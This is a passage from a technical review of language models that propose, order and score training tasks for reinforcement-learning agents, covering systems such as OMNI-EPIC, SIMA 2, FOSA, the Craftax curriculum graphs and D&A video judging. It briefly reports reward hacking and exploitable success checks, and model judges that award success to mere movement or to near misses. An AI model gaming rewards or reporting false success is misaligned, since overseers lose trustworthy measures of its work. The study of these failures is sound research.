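Voyager could propose only what Minecraft already offered. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) also had language models create the world for each task. One model call describes a task in words, and another turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. The code defines the objects, their movements, the starting positions, the reward and the conditions that end an episode. For a bridge with moving segments, the code builds and moves the segments, rewards progress across the bridge, and ends the episode if the robot falls off. If the code fails to run, the error messages go back to the model, up to five times.

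The model also writes a separate success check. For the task "run forward", the reward might be higher for faster, more natural running, while the check only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. Training does not optimise the check, so it does not push the learner to exploit the check's flaws. But the same model writes the reward and the check, so it can misinterpret the task in both.

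The system generates new tasks from an archive of tasks it has learned or failed to learn. It picks one at random, retrieves the tasks most similar to it, and prompts a model for a new task that is learnable and interesting. Another model call compares the proposal with its closest neighbours and discards it if it adds too little. Without such a filter, a system could generate endless learnable variants of the same task, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions.

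A simulated wheeled robot with six possible actions then trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task already learned. If the robot fails, the model may simplify the world or change the reward before another attempt.

In one run, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed to learn six, and the filter discarded one. After the robot crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model combined the two. The robot failed to push a box on a moving platform, and later platform tasks involved no pushing. When an obstacle course proved too hard, the model proposed one with fewer obstacles.

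A task counted as learned if the robot passed the check the model had written. Participants in a 50-person study agreed with such verdicts 72.7 per cent of the time. At that rate, they would dispute about six of the run's 22. Later proposals then build on the false successes, as in *Game On*.

### SIMA 2: setting tasks and scoring the attempts

The success checks in OMNI-EPIC read the simulator's internal state, which commercial video games rarely expose. In such games, code can check only what it can detect from the screen or the player's inputs, such as a pop-up message. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind project, uses checks of this kind for many tasks and scores the rest with a model that watches the video. The system consists of a task setter, an agent that plays, and a reward model, all based on Google's Gemini.

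The agent, which is the learner, sees the screen and operates the keyboard and mouse, as a human player would. It was already well trained when it started to improve by itself. The team had fine-tuned Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Gemini, mostly on recordings of people playing, and had then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks with programmed checks. People suggested most of those tasks after exploring the surroundings of a random game state, and the team removed any that a person could not finish in time. In the self-improvement experiments, the task setter suggests the tasks instead.

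Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2 per cent of the tasks across the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0 per cent, despite considerable work on the prompts. The experimenter model therefore cannot demonstrate the skills it is used to develop. It can still help if proposing a suitable task and recognising success are easier than pressing the right keys at the right moment.

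The task setter is Gemini, prompted to give instructions that the agent can probably carry out from the current state. It runs alongside the game and can change the task as the situation changes. The team can steer it through the prompt, for example by including the agent's latest results so that the task setter focuses on weak skills.

The reward model is also Gemini with a prompt. It scores the video of each episode from 0 to 100 using a written rubric, which covers whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team settled the wording by comparing the scores with people's preferences between pairs of episodes from a small set of recordings. The agent then trains on its own scored episodes, and the cycle repeats.

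The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never seen in training. They began with a fixed set of tasks and no task setter, to test whether the agent could improve from the scores alone. The tasks included gathering berries, putting out a campfire, walking to a rain collector and opening a particular menu. At first, the agent reached 50 points on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it reached 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for hours.

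These scores come from the same reward model that trained the agent, so some of the rise may reflect behaviour that Gemini overrates. The comparison with people has the same weakness. The rubric penalises unnecessary actions, so a human player who looks around before picking the berries may lose points for a habit that training has removed from the agent.

In the open-ended experiment, Gemini chose the tasks too. The prompt directed it towards gathering, crafting, building and using menus. The agent struggled with ASKA's crafting menu at first, so Gemini focused its tasks on the menu until the agent learned to use it. People then guided the agent by hand through the game's technology tree, in which each item or building unlocks others. The self-improved agent got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

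This is better evidence than the fixed-task scores because the shelter exists in the game however the reward model scores the video. It still doesn't show how good Gemini's proposals were, because no comparison agent trained for as long on random or human-written tasks, and the team had already directed the task setter toward the skills that the technology tree requires.

A final experiment used Genie 3, a model that generates explorable, photorealistic scenes from a text description. The agent trained in urban scenes and was tested in natural ones. Most tasks involved navigation, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop or walking to a red mushroom. Gemini again judged the agent's attempts. Scores rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The tasks came from fixed sets, so the experiment is evidence for the scoring and training method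 but not for task proposal.

### Tasks that sound easy and are hard to learn

SIMA 2's task setter has to guess what the agent can achieve from the screen and general knowledge. That may work for a game character that moves roughly like a person, but other bodies are harder to predict. In *Generative Flow on Symbolic Abstractions for Embodiment Capability Discovery*, Yu and Liu (2026) trained a wheeled vehicle, a robotic hand, a four-legged robot and a humanoid to measure what each could learn.

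For every proposed task, they train a new policy in simulation with a fixed budget. They record the success rate at the start of training, J₀, and at the end, J. If J is higher than J₀, the task's frontier score is

F = 4J(1 − J) × (J − J₀)/J,

and otherwise it is zero. The first factor is largest when the trained policy succeeds half the time. The second is the share of the final success that came from training. A task that goes from 0 to 0.5 scores 1. One that goes from 0 to 0.9 scores 0.36, because the robot has nearly mastered it, and one that goes from 0.4 to 0.5 scores only 0.2, because the robot could do most of it beforehand. The score thus measures whether a task is both learnable and not yet mastered, which a proposer would otherwise have to guess.

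The FOSA system assembles tasks from a fixed vocabulary of objects, goals and conditions, such as a ramp, low friction and a speed to maintain. A small neural network chooses the pieces and learns which tasks to favour from the frontier scores and a bonus for novelty. A language model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, suggests which pieces might fit and turns the finished description into a simulation with a reward.

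For comparison, Yu and Liu had the same language model propose each task directly. Its prompt described the robot and simulator and listed the results of the last 20 tasks. It also explained the goal of proposing a task whose success rate would start near zero and end between 10 and 90 per cent.

Each method trained policies for 256 tasks per robot. Yu and Liu then combined these into one policy per robot and tested it on four new tasks in simulation. They also tested the vehicle and the four-legged robot in the real world, each on four new tasks with six attempts per task. The table gives the average normalised reward in simulation and the number of real-world successes.

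| How the tasks were chosen | Reward in simulation | Real-world successes out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model proposes directly | 0.46 | 6 |
| Tree search guided by a language model | 0.43 | 4 |
| Random valid pieces | 0.55 | 4 |
| Tree search without a language model | 0.63 | 4 |
| Tree search with learned predictions | 0.61 | 7 |
| Pieces favoured by a language model | 0.74 | 8 |
| FOSA | 0.83 | 18 |

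The language model's direct proposals had no clear advantage over random choice. They did somewhat worse in simulation and slightly better on real robots. The random method did have some help, because the fixed vocabulary and its rules exclude many impossible tasks in advance. (The main text describes this method as using a novelty bonus, but the supplement says that it drew each piece at random from the valid ones.)

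The language model was more useful when it worked within the vocabulary. Letting it favour some pieces over others raised the average from 0.55 to 0.74. The gain came from the vehicle, the hand and the four-legged robot, while the humanoid's average fell from 0.78 to 0.50. Yu and Liu conclude that language is a good guide when tasks that sound hard are hard, but a poor one when the outcome depends on whole-body balance.

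Appearances were misleading in several cases. The hand never learned to turn a simple cube, but it learned to turn a ball of similar size in more than half of the tasks that required it. Halving the vehicle's wheel torque made almost no difference to how well it kept to a set speed.

These results come from one discovery run per method and robot, using a single language model that is far from the strongest available. Yu and Liu expect a better model to complement the measurements rather than replace them, but they did not test this. Measuring is also slow, because every proposal needs its own training run, which took a median of 1.1 to 2.2 hours depending on the robot. Shorter trials might be enough, since 85 to 96 per cent of the frontier tasks could already be identified from the scores after 56 per cent of the training.

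### Changing the settings of a task generator

When the learner is a language model, its tasks often come from a program with adjustable settings. The experimenter can then propose new settings instead of individual tasks. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) call a model that does this an environment engineer, and they used the learner itself as the engineer.

The learner was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. Each puzzle shows several agents on a grid with holes, and the model has to write a path for each agent so that all of them reach their goals without colliding or falling in. For each grid size from 3×3 to 10×10, three settings control the share of puzzles of that size, the density of holes, and how many require an agent to wait for another. Every round has 4,000 puzzles in total.

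After each round of training, the model reads a breakdown of its failures by type and grid size and writes the settings for the next round. The training puzzles have two agents and the test puzzles have three to five. A program checks the solution to every proposed task, but the model cannot propose anything outside this one family of puzzles.

The table shows the percentage of valid solutions on the test puzzles.

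| Who chose the training settings | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one random configuration throughout) | 40.4 | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 45.2 | 27.6 | 16.0 |
| The learner at its current stage | 51.7 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
| The same, with full training details in the prompt | 38.8 | 24.8 | 14.2 |

Only the untrained Qwen3-4B counts as an experimenter model without fine-tuning, and its settings beat the random configuration by one to five points. In its first redesign, it dropped all grids larger than 6×6. The partly trained learner kept every size but gave the largest grids only 5 per cent of the puzzles, later 3 per cent, and shifted some of the training to 7×7, where it still had room to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest that training on a task makes a model better at diagnosing its own weaknesses.

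They also describe their small model as a better environment designer than much larger models from OpenAI and Google. Their comparison does not support this, because the larger models were tested only on solving the puzzles and did not design any environments. How well a strong released model would design them remains an open question.

The bottom row of the table shows how much the results depend on the prompt. The successful prompt told the model which training round it was in. When Chen and colleagues added the training algorithm, the reward formula and other settings to the prompt, the results fell below those of the unadjusted configuration. They had also chosen the successful prompt from six versions based on performance on the same benchmarks, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

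With two of the weaker prompts, the model rewrote nearly every setting between rounds and often made performance worse on grid sizes where it had been good. Another weak prompt included the model's own summary of the previous round, and the model followed that summary even where the new failure counts did not support it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend giving the model facts about the run rather than earlier interpretations of them.

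### Whether the proposals are too much alike

A common objection to all these systems is that language models keep proposing the same few ideas. Gemini's 27 distinct proposals in *Game On* are weak evidence for this, because three blocks do not allow very many different tasks. The SIMA Team report no measure of how varied their task setter's proposals were.

A model that generates its own training tasks tends to produce those it assigns high probability, and *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* argues that this favours tidy, familiar tasks over rare and demanding ones. Asking for variety may not help. *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains language models to use software tools, reports that a general request for diverse tasks produces a few recurring patterns. Using several models may also help less than hoped. *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) cites evidence that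 different models give similar outputs, and that training models to align with human preferences makes this worse.

*R-Diverse* (2026) uses the term "diversity illusion" for sets of questions that look different but exercise the same reasoning skills. A sum about apples and a sum about trains would be a simple example. Measures that compare only the wording of tasks can miss this lack of variety.

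Faldor and colleagues ran one of the more direct tests of possible remedies. In long runs of OMNI-EPIC, they skipped training and assumed the robot would learn every task. They converted each task's description and code into a vector, projected the vectors onto a plane, divided the plane into a grid and counted the occupied cells. The full system filled significantly more cells than a version without the archive, and more than a version that neither asked for interesting tasks nor filtered out dull ones. Each version ran only three times, and the vectors reflect how a task is written rather than what the robot would learn from it.

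They also ran the three versions with real training and counted the tasks that were new, suitably difficult and eventually solved. The full system again did best. Here a language model judged which tasks were interestingly new, which favours the full system because it had already selected its tasks by that criterion.

Another remedy is to let software make some of the choices. In *Tool-R0*, software randomly draws a subject area, a type of conversation, the number of available tools and the number of tool calls, and inserts them into the prompt. The user defines the options and their weights, so the variety doesn't depend on the model's tendencies but is limited to what the user thought of. *R-Diverse* compares questions by the skills they require and reports longer-lasting improvement than earlier methods. Both systems also train the model that proposes the tasks, so their results may not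 apply to a released model that only receives a prompt.

FOSA counts how often each component of a task has appeared before. A component that has appeared in three earlier tasks gets half the novelty bonus of a new one. Yu and Liu also varied how strongly the system favours high-scoring tasks. They estimate that making this preference four times as strong would raise the expected frontier score by at most 16 per cent, but would lose more than a third of the goal types on the four-legged robot.

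## Ordering tasks into a curriculum

Given a set of tasks, the experimenter must decide which one the learner trains on next. Voyager and SIMA 2 make this decision when they propose a task, because they propose one new task at a time. When the tasks are fixed in advance, ordering them is a separate problem, and software already solved it using measured success rates before language models could help. An experimenter model is useful here only if it adds something to those measurements.

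### Learning progress as a rule

The usual rule is to train most on the tasks with the greatest learning progress, meaning the largest recent rise in performance. Suppose the block-stacking arm reaches a block 98 per cent of the time, never completes a tower, and has improved at lifting from 20 to 35 per cent over the last few rounds. Under this rule, most of the training goes to lifting, and nobody has to specify in advance which tasks are already mastered and which are still too hard.

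Success rates are noisy, so software usually estimates progress from several measurements, for example as the slope of a straight line fitted through them. Many systems ignore the sign of the slope, so skills the learner is forgetting also get more training. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes a variant that lets the learner adapt to a task before each measurement, but leaves it to future work.

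Any such estimate can be wrong or out of date, so most systems pick tasks at random, with higher-scoring tasks more likely to be picked, and ignore the scores for part of the training.

### When the rule gives the best order

Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, work out when this rule is optimal. They assume that the experimenter wants to maximise

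Σₘ w(m) P(m)

at the end of training, where P(m) is the learner's success rate on task m and w(m) is the importance of that task. The rule treats past progress on a task as a forecast of what another round of training on it would add. If the forecasts rank the tasks correctly, training on the top one is the best choice under three conditions:

1. All tasks are equally important. This fails whenever the experimenter cares about one task and uses the others only as practice. The remedy is simple, since the software can multiply each forecast by w(m).

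2. Training on one task has no immediate effect on the others. This rarely holds when one network learns every task, because each update changes weights that all the tasks share. Practice at lifting a red block will probably improve the lifting of a green one, and it may also make the arm worse at something else.

3. Training on one task does not change what later training can achieve. This fails for any skill that opens the way to another. An arm that cannot lift gains nothing from practising towers, but the same practice may pay off once it can.

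Without these conditions, the value of training on m has three parts:

value(m) = w(m) × gain on m now + Σ w(t) × gain on every other task t now + weighted gains on all tasks in later rounds.

The gains are expected values, and the last part assumes the experimenter chooses well from then on. The plain rule estimates only the gain on m.

Even that estimate fails when the learner has never succeeded at a task, because its measured progress is zero whether the first success is one round away or a thousand. Measuring how training on one task affects the others also takes a lot of compute. With 256 tasks, an experimenter would have to train on each one separately and test the result on the other 255, and the findings would go out of date as the learner improved.

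### Two graphs from a language model

Pappalardo and colleagues get the missing information by asking a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, before training starts. They test this in Craftax, a grid-based survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures on nine floors. The prompt explains the game's rules at length, lists the goals and describes how the learner trains.

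The first graph records which tasks help which others. Gemini draws an arrow from task s to task t if learning s should improve performance on t directly or make later training on t more productive. The prompt includes a warning against simply copying the game's order of prerequisites. Wood in the player's inventory disappears when an episode ends, so collecting it helps another task only through what the policy has learned. A harder task may also help an easier one. Gemini goes through all pairs five times, with the goals in a different order each time. The weight C(s,t) of an arrow is the share of rounds in which it appeared.

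The second graph records what the learner should be able to do before direct training on a task is likely to work. For each task, Gemini either labels it learnable from scratch or lists one to three other tasks as evidence that the learner is ready. The weights, E(s,m), again come from the answers in five rounds, and they add up to 1 for each task m. Judging by the batch sizes, the two graphs take about 480 queries, which is few compared with more than a billion training steps.

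During training, the software combines the first graph with measured progress:

S(m) = |LP(m)|^ρ × [w̃(m) + α D̃(m)].

S(m) is the priority of task m. LP(m) is the slope of a line fitted to up to seven recent success rates, and the exponent ρ, set to ½, reduces the differences between large and small slopes. w̃(m) is the task's own importance, and D̃(m) is its downstream potential, the benefit that learning it should bring to other tasks. α, set to 1, determines how much that benefit counts.

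The potential, before scaling, is

D(m) = Σₜ w(t) × max [κ^k × C₁ × … × Cₖ].

The sum covers the other tasks t that the learner has not yet mastered. A task counts as mastered at a success rate of 90 per cent. The maximum is taken over all paths of one or two arrows from m to t. For each path, k is the number of arrows, C₁ to Cₖ are their weights, and κ, set to 0.3, discounts longer paths. Arrows into a mastered task no longer count. The tildes in the first formula mark scaled values. The software divides w by its average over the tasks that currently show progress, and divides D by the larger of the averages of D and w over those tasks.

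Since the formula multiplies by measured progress, a task without any progress gets a priority of zero however useful Gemini thinks it is. The second graph covers this gap. For tasks with a success rate of 5 per cent or less, the software calculates a readiness score,

f(m) = E(scratch, m) + Σₛ E(s,m) P(s),

which rises as the learner gets better at the tasks named as evidence. It then computes a second priority with f(m) in place of |LP(m)|^ρ. The main priority controls 80 per cent of the training, the readiness version 10 per cent, and random choice the remaining 10 per cent.

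### A worked example with three tasks

The numbers in this example are invented. A learner has two rounds of training left and three equally important tasks.

| | See a cow | Hold two pieces of wood | Place a crafting table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Recent progress per round | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Helps | nothing | crafting table, C = 1 | nothing |

The plain rule selects the cow and then the wood, which adds 0.16 + 0.12 = 0.28 to the summed success rates. But if a round on wood made the table learnable, and a round on the table then added 0.25, wood followed by the table would add 0.12 + 0.25 = 0.37, so the cow would be the wrong first choice.

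With the graph, the wood task has a potential of 1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which the scaling leaves unchanged. Its priority is √0.12 × (1 + 0.3) ≈ 0.45, while the cow's is √0.16 × 1 = 0.40. The wood task now narrowly ranks first, and its share of the main training budget rises from 46 to 53 per cent. The table task gets the whole 10 per cent readiness budget, because it is the only task with a low success rate and the learner already has some skill with wood.

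The effect is much larger when only the table task matters. The wood and cow tasks then have no importance of their own, and there is no progress on the table task, so a rule that multiplies progress by importance scores all three zero and chooses among them at random. With the graph, the wood task gets the entire main budget.

### The test on 256 goals

Pappalardo and colleagues wrote 256 goals for Craftax, ranging from seeing a cow to reaching the last floor. The learner receives a goal as text and earns a reward of 1 for achieving it and 0 otherwise. At each curriculum decision, the software draws 64 goals, and the learner pursues each one in eight copies of the game for 4,096 steps.

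In one set of experiments, only a single target counted in each experiment, and the other goals served as practice. The four targets were reaching the Dungeon on the first floor down, defeating a skeleton, holding 64 pieces of wood, and placing a furnace. After 1.5 billion steps, the average success rates over five runs were as follows.

| Target | Learning progress alone | With both graphs |
|---|---|---|
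| Dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Furnace | 0% | 79% |

On the skeleton, both methods ended at a similar level, but the version with graphs reached 50 per cent sooner in every pair of runs. Training on the target alone ended with no success on any of the four. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points for the Dungeon.

Most of the benefit came from the graph of which tasks help which. Without it, no method had any success on the wood or furnace targets at the end of training. The readiness graph made some improvements happen earlier and delayed one on the furnace target, but it did not consistently raise the final success rate.

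As the worked example suggests, the baseline in these experiments is weak because a rule weighted by importance gives no basis for preferring one practice goal over another until the learner first succeeds at the target. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore also tried giving the target half of the total importance and spreading the rest over the other goals. The baseline then learned to defeat skeletons faster, though still more slowly than the version with graphs. It got worse at reaching the Dungeon and still failed on wood and the furnace.

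They also scrambled the labels on the first graph, so its arrows joined the wrong goals. This version kept some of the advantage. But in the successful Dungeon and furnace runs, the scrambled graph happened to favour a real stepping stone, such as approaching the ladder or getting a wooden pickaxe. With only five runs per target, it is hard to tell how much of the gain depends on correct arrows and how much on concentrating practice on a few goals.

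The choice of targets also makes the results look somewhat better than they should. Pappalardo and colleagues tried six candidate targets and kept the four on which at least one method succeeded in a first run, and the reported averages include that run. Only methods with the first graph ever finished with any success on the wood and furnace targets, so those two stayed in the test because that graph had worked on them.

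In the second set of experiments, all 256 goals counted equally. The basic learner, which could use only the game's own actions, learned somewhat faster with the graphs but ended at about the same level, with an average success rate of roughly 13 per cent. About 94 per cent of the goals achieved with either method were also achieved with the other. When every goal counts, the plain rule trains on wood anyway, because wood is itself a goal and the learner makes progress on it. The graph can still change when the learner practises getting wood, but it has less influence on whether the learner practises it at all.

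A second learner could also use its own skills: once its success rate on a goal reached one third, it could pursue that goal for 32 steps during another task. With the graphs, this learner's average success rate was 31.3 per cent, against 25.5 per cent without them, and it had at least some success on 41.3 per cent of the goals rather than 31.6 per cent. The reason may be that learning a widely useful goal gives this learner a skill it can use to reach many others, whereas the basic learner relies on what carries over through shared weights. This explanation is a conjecture, because Gemini also drew new graphs for this learner and the scrambled-graph control covered only the single targets.

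Craftax suits the method well because the prompt contained the recipes and rules, and many of the useful relations between goals follow from them. A short program could have derived a graph from the recipes, but Pappalardo and colleagues did not test one. Such a program would need a formal list of recipes, whereas a language model can work from a description.

### Removing uninteresting tasks

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), the forerunner of OMNI-EPIC, shows a language model what the learner already does well and asks which of the remaining tasks people would find interesting. It then multiplies the sampling weight of every task the model judges boring by 0.001. A rule based on progress alone would keep training on the endless learnable variants that OMNI-EPIC also filters out, because the learner makes progress on each one.

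*OMNI* measures progress by comparing a fast and a slow running average of the success rate. It magnifies differences at low success rates, where the first signs of learning appear, and corrects for the success that random actions would achieve.

The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones, and 1,023 that the software always counted as failures. The boring tasks were mostly repetitions, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood. A task counted as learned once its success rate reached 20 per cent.

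| How tasks were chosen | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | All learnable tasks learned, of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| Learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

Progress measurements accounted for most of the improvement over random choice, because they exclude the impossible tasks. The language model, GPT-3 in this test, added the rest. The learner even learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly trained on them. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the learner mastered one task with random choice, four with progress measurements alone, and eight with the language model added. Replacing the language model's labels with correct ones from the researchers hardly improved the results in either environment.

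That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had designed the boring tasks to be recognisable from their names. A task can also be useful without being interesting. In the Craftax experiment, the successful runs on the 64-wood target practised collecting smaller amounts of wood first, and *OMNI*'s filter would probably have rejected those smaller targets as repetitions. The filter suits an experimenter who wants a broad range of skills, while the graph suits one who wants a particular skill.

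Zhang, Lehman and colleagues also anticipated the readiness graph. They argue that a learner that handles delicate objects well may be ready to peel an egg even if it has never earned a reward for doing so, and that a language model could recognise this readiness, which a success rate would not show. The Craftax results offer only modest support, since the readiness graph sped up some learning but did not reliably improve the outcome.

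### Splitting one target into a sequence

An experimenter with a single target task can also have the model write the whole sequence of tasks. *CurricuLLM* (Ryu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) does this with GPT-4 Turbo. The model receives a description of the robot, its measurable variables and the target task, and writes at most five subtasks, the last of which is the target itself. For a humanoid learning to run, the sequence began with balancing and then walking slowly.

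For each subtask, another model call writes several versions of the reward code. The system trains a policy with each version, starting from the best policy of the previous subtask. A third call reads statistics from the resulting episodes and picks the policy that best fits the description. The rewards for later subtasks include parts of the earlier ones, to keep the robot from forgetting what it has learned.

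In simulation, the humanoid trained on the sequence of tasks deviated from the commanded speed by 0.46 metres per second on average and failed in 8.8 per cent of episodes. With a reward that experts had tuned by hand, the figures were 0.41 and 7.3 per cent. With a single reward that the language model wrote for the final task, they were 1.13 and 28.6 per cent. The sequence clearly helped, but it also produced more detailed rewards, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the order of the tasks. On a maze task, for example, the single reward was given only for reaching the goal, while the final reward from the sequence also encouraged speed and stability.

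CurricuLLM fixes its sequence at the start and gives each subtask the same amount of training, regardless of the learning curves. Its success rates varied widely with the quality of the sequence, and Ryu and colleagues say the next step is to use learning curves. AURA, by contrast, can revise later stages based on earlier results. In a comparison by Zhu and colleagues, CurricuLLM's learning curves levelled off early.

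In *LEACL* (Heravi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini splits a robot task into subtasks, defines what can vary within each one, such as how far a drawer has to open, and orders sample settings from easy to hard. A standard curriculum algorithm then adjusts the difficulty to the learner's measured performance. The learner receives a reward only for completing the subtask. The table shows success rates in per cent for five tasks.

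| | Drawer | Bowl on plate | Ketchup in basket | Pot on stove | Mug in microwave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks only | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Subtasks with expert-written rewards | 99 | 71 | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Language model and adaptive difficulty | 100 | 91 | 89 | 61 | 76 |
| Human experts and adaptive difficulty | 100 | 96 | 86 | 80 | 89 |

Human experts wrote the subtasks in the top row, so the failures there were not caused by a language model's planning. Even a short step such as grasping a handle was too hard to learn when only complete success earned a reward. The language model came close to the experts on three tasks and fell clearly behind on the two involving appliances. The experts needed several attempts to design their curricula, whereas the model's worked without revision, though it relied on a set of conditions that people had prepared for the simulator.

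*ContinualSkillBench* (2026) orders 100 tasks for language-model agents by asking a model, pair by pair, whether one task would teach skills useful for another. It discards any judgment that a task from a harder level helps one from an easier level, and puts the tasks that help the most others first. The order is not corrected afterward, so a mistaken judgment can leave a task permanently out of place.

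### When measurements are enough

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, make a good case for doing without an experimenter model. Their learners are language models trained with GRPO on a mixture of mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. Earlier systems of this kind favoured tasks with large advantages, since those produce large updates. If a learner gets a share p of its attempts right, the average size of the advantages in a group is 2√(p(1−p)). This is greatest at p = 0.5, so a task on which the learner is stuck at 50 per cent keeps the highest possible score.

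PAC corrects for this by multiplying the average advantage by 1 plus the task's share of recent progress:

u(m) = (1 + progress share) × average size of the advantages.

The progress share is the slope of the task's average reward divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes, so it is negative for a task that is getting worse. The software keeps an estimate of each task's usefulness and its uncertainty. For every training question, it draws a random value from each estimate and picks the task with the highest draw. Tasks with few recent measurements have more uncertain estimates, so they are still picked occasionally.

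With a learner of 7 billion parameters, the method averaged 0.517 across the three subjects, compared with 0.487 for the best earlier method and 0.435 for random choice. With 32 billion parameters, the scores were 0.600, 0.589 and 0.556, in the same order. Removing the progress term lowered the score most, because the software then kept training on logic puzzles after the learner had stopped improving at them. The full method scored 9.5 per cent higher than the version without progress, but only 3.0 per cent higher than one that used progress without advantages.

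These experiments favoured measurement because the mixtures contained only three to nine groups of tasks, a checker scored every answer, and all the subjects counted in the final result. If a few rounds of training show which scores are rising, a language model's opinion about whether programming helps with logic puzzles would add little. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot directly measure how training on one task affects another. Such effects appear only later, in the rewards of the tasks that benefit, and the software has no record of which training caused them.

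Prior knowledge helps most when the learner has not yet succeeded at the target task and could practice on many others. A description of the game then gives a reason to choose wood over cows, which measurements do not. Prior knowledge helps less when every task already produces rewards. It may also mislead when difficulty depends on physical details that a description leaves out, as with the robotic hand that could turn a ball but never learned to turn a cube. The Craftax system only partly protects against such errors. It lowers the priority of a useless practice task once the learner stops improving at it, but Pappalardo and colleagues never revise the arrows during training, even if practice on one task repeatedly fails to help another.

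## Judging from video whether an attempt succeeded and how far it got

The ordering rules in the last section all use success rates. In Craftax, the game's code reports whether the player reached a goal. A real robot has no such code, and often the only record of an attempt is a video that someone has to judge.

An experimenter may want three judgements of a video of an episode in which the stacking arm puts the red block on the blue one, knocks it off while pulling away, then picks it up and puts it back.

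1. Success at the end. The tower stands, so the answer is yes. This is enough to calculate a success rate or pay out a single reward.

2. Progress during the episode. A progress estimate gives each moment a score, usually from 0 to 1. Here it should climb, drop when the block falls, and climb again. Used as a reward, it gives feedback even to a learner that hardly ever finishes the task.

3. Failure and recovery. The experimenter wants to know when the mistake began and whether the correction worked, for example to keep the good parts of a flawed episode as training data.

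We could answer all three questions from a perfect progress curve, but models that do well on the first two often do poorly on the third.

### Four ways to get a score from a model

The simplest method is to show the model the video and the instruction and ask for a number, as SIMA 2's scoring model does with its rubric. This can fail. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.3 to score each moment of a video of a robot folding a shirt, but gave it the instruction "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a short program that measured how much the picture changed from one frame to the next, so any movement earned a reward. Memmel and colleagues call this confirmation bias. A model that knows what the robot is supposed to do tends to assume that the robot is doing it.

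A second method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames before the model scores them. The model can't simply give later frames higher scores, so it has to judge each frame by its content. But the model also loses the order of events, which matters when the same view occurs at two different stages of a task.

The third method avoids asking for a number. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, show the model the video up to time t with the statement that the robot completes the task, and ask whether the statement is true. They then read off the probability that the model's next token is "True":

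r(t) = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction).

If this probability rises from 0.01 to 0.2 and then 0.9 as the video gets longer, the score rises from −4.6 to −1.6 and then −0.1. Chen and colleagues first tried using the probability of the words in the instruction. This worked less well, and they suspect this is because a model assigns the word "apple" a high probability whenever an apple is in view, whether or not the robot has peeled it. TOPReward needs token probabilities, which some proprietary models don't provide.

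The fourth method, Describe and Assess (D&A), separates looking from scoring:

1. One model call lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. A second call receives this list and a few frames from the whole episode, typically eight, but not the instruction. It describes what the robot did.
3. A third call receives the instruction and the description. It first writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete, then scores each described moment against that criterion.

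Software fills in the scores between the frames. The call that lists the objects includes the instruction, because otherwise the description might be just "a book" when the task depends on which book.

Memmel and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They used Gemini 3.7 Flash and measured how well the final scores ranked good, mediocre and failed episodes, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no agreement.

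| Version | Rank agreement |
|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 0.486 |
| Direct scoring with a written success criterion | 0.561 |
| Criterion and separate description, no object list | 0.457 |
| Full method | 0.626 |

Separating the description from the scoring made the results worse until the object list was added, because the description left out things the task depended on. (The paper's text reports larger gains than its table, 0.18 for the criterion and 0.26 for the full method.)

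On a second benchmark, built by the same team from 54 recordings, the full method scored 0.67 with Gemini 3 Flash, compared with about 0.44 for direct scoring, 0.27 for GVL and 0.24 for TOPReward. In one task, pressing the enter key on a keyboard, the only sign of success was a small change on the screen, which the final frame did not show. D&A distinguished a successful attempt from a near miss, while direct scoring, GVL and TOPReward gave both a high score. *SOLE-R1* (2026), a model trained to supply rewards for robots and designed to resist reward hacking, scored the near miss as a success.

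D&A also improved with better underlying models, across 28 models from four families. But it needs the whole episode before it can score any part of it, so it can't warn of a failure while the robot is still moving. It is also limited to what words can express, so it is a poor fit for tasks where success depends on a few millimetres.

### A judge that only watches the clock

The usual measure of a progress estimate is value-order correlation, or VOC. It compares the order of the scores with the order of the frames in a recording of a successful attempt. If there are n frames and no ties,

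VOC = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between frame i's position in time and the rank of its score. This is the Spearman rank correlation. It is 1 if the scores always rise, −1 if they always fall, and about 0 if they are unrelated to time.

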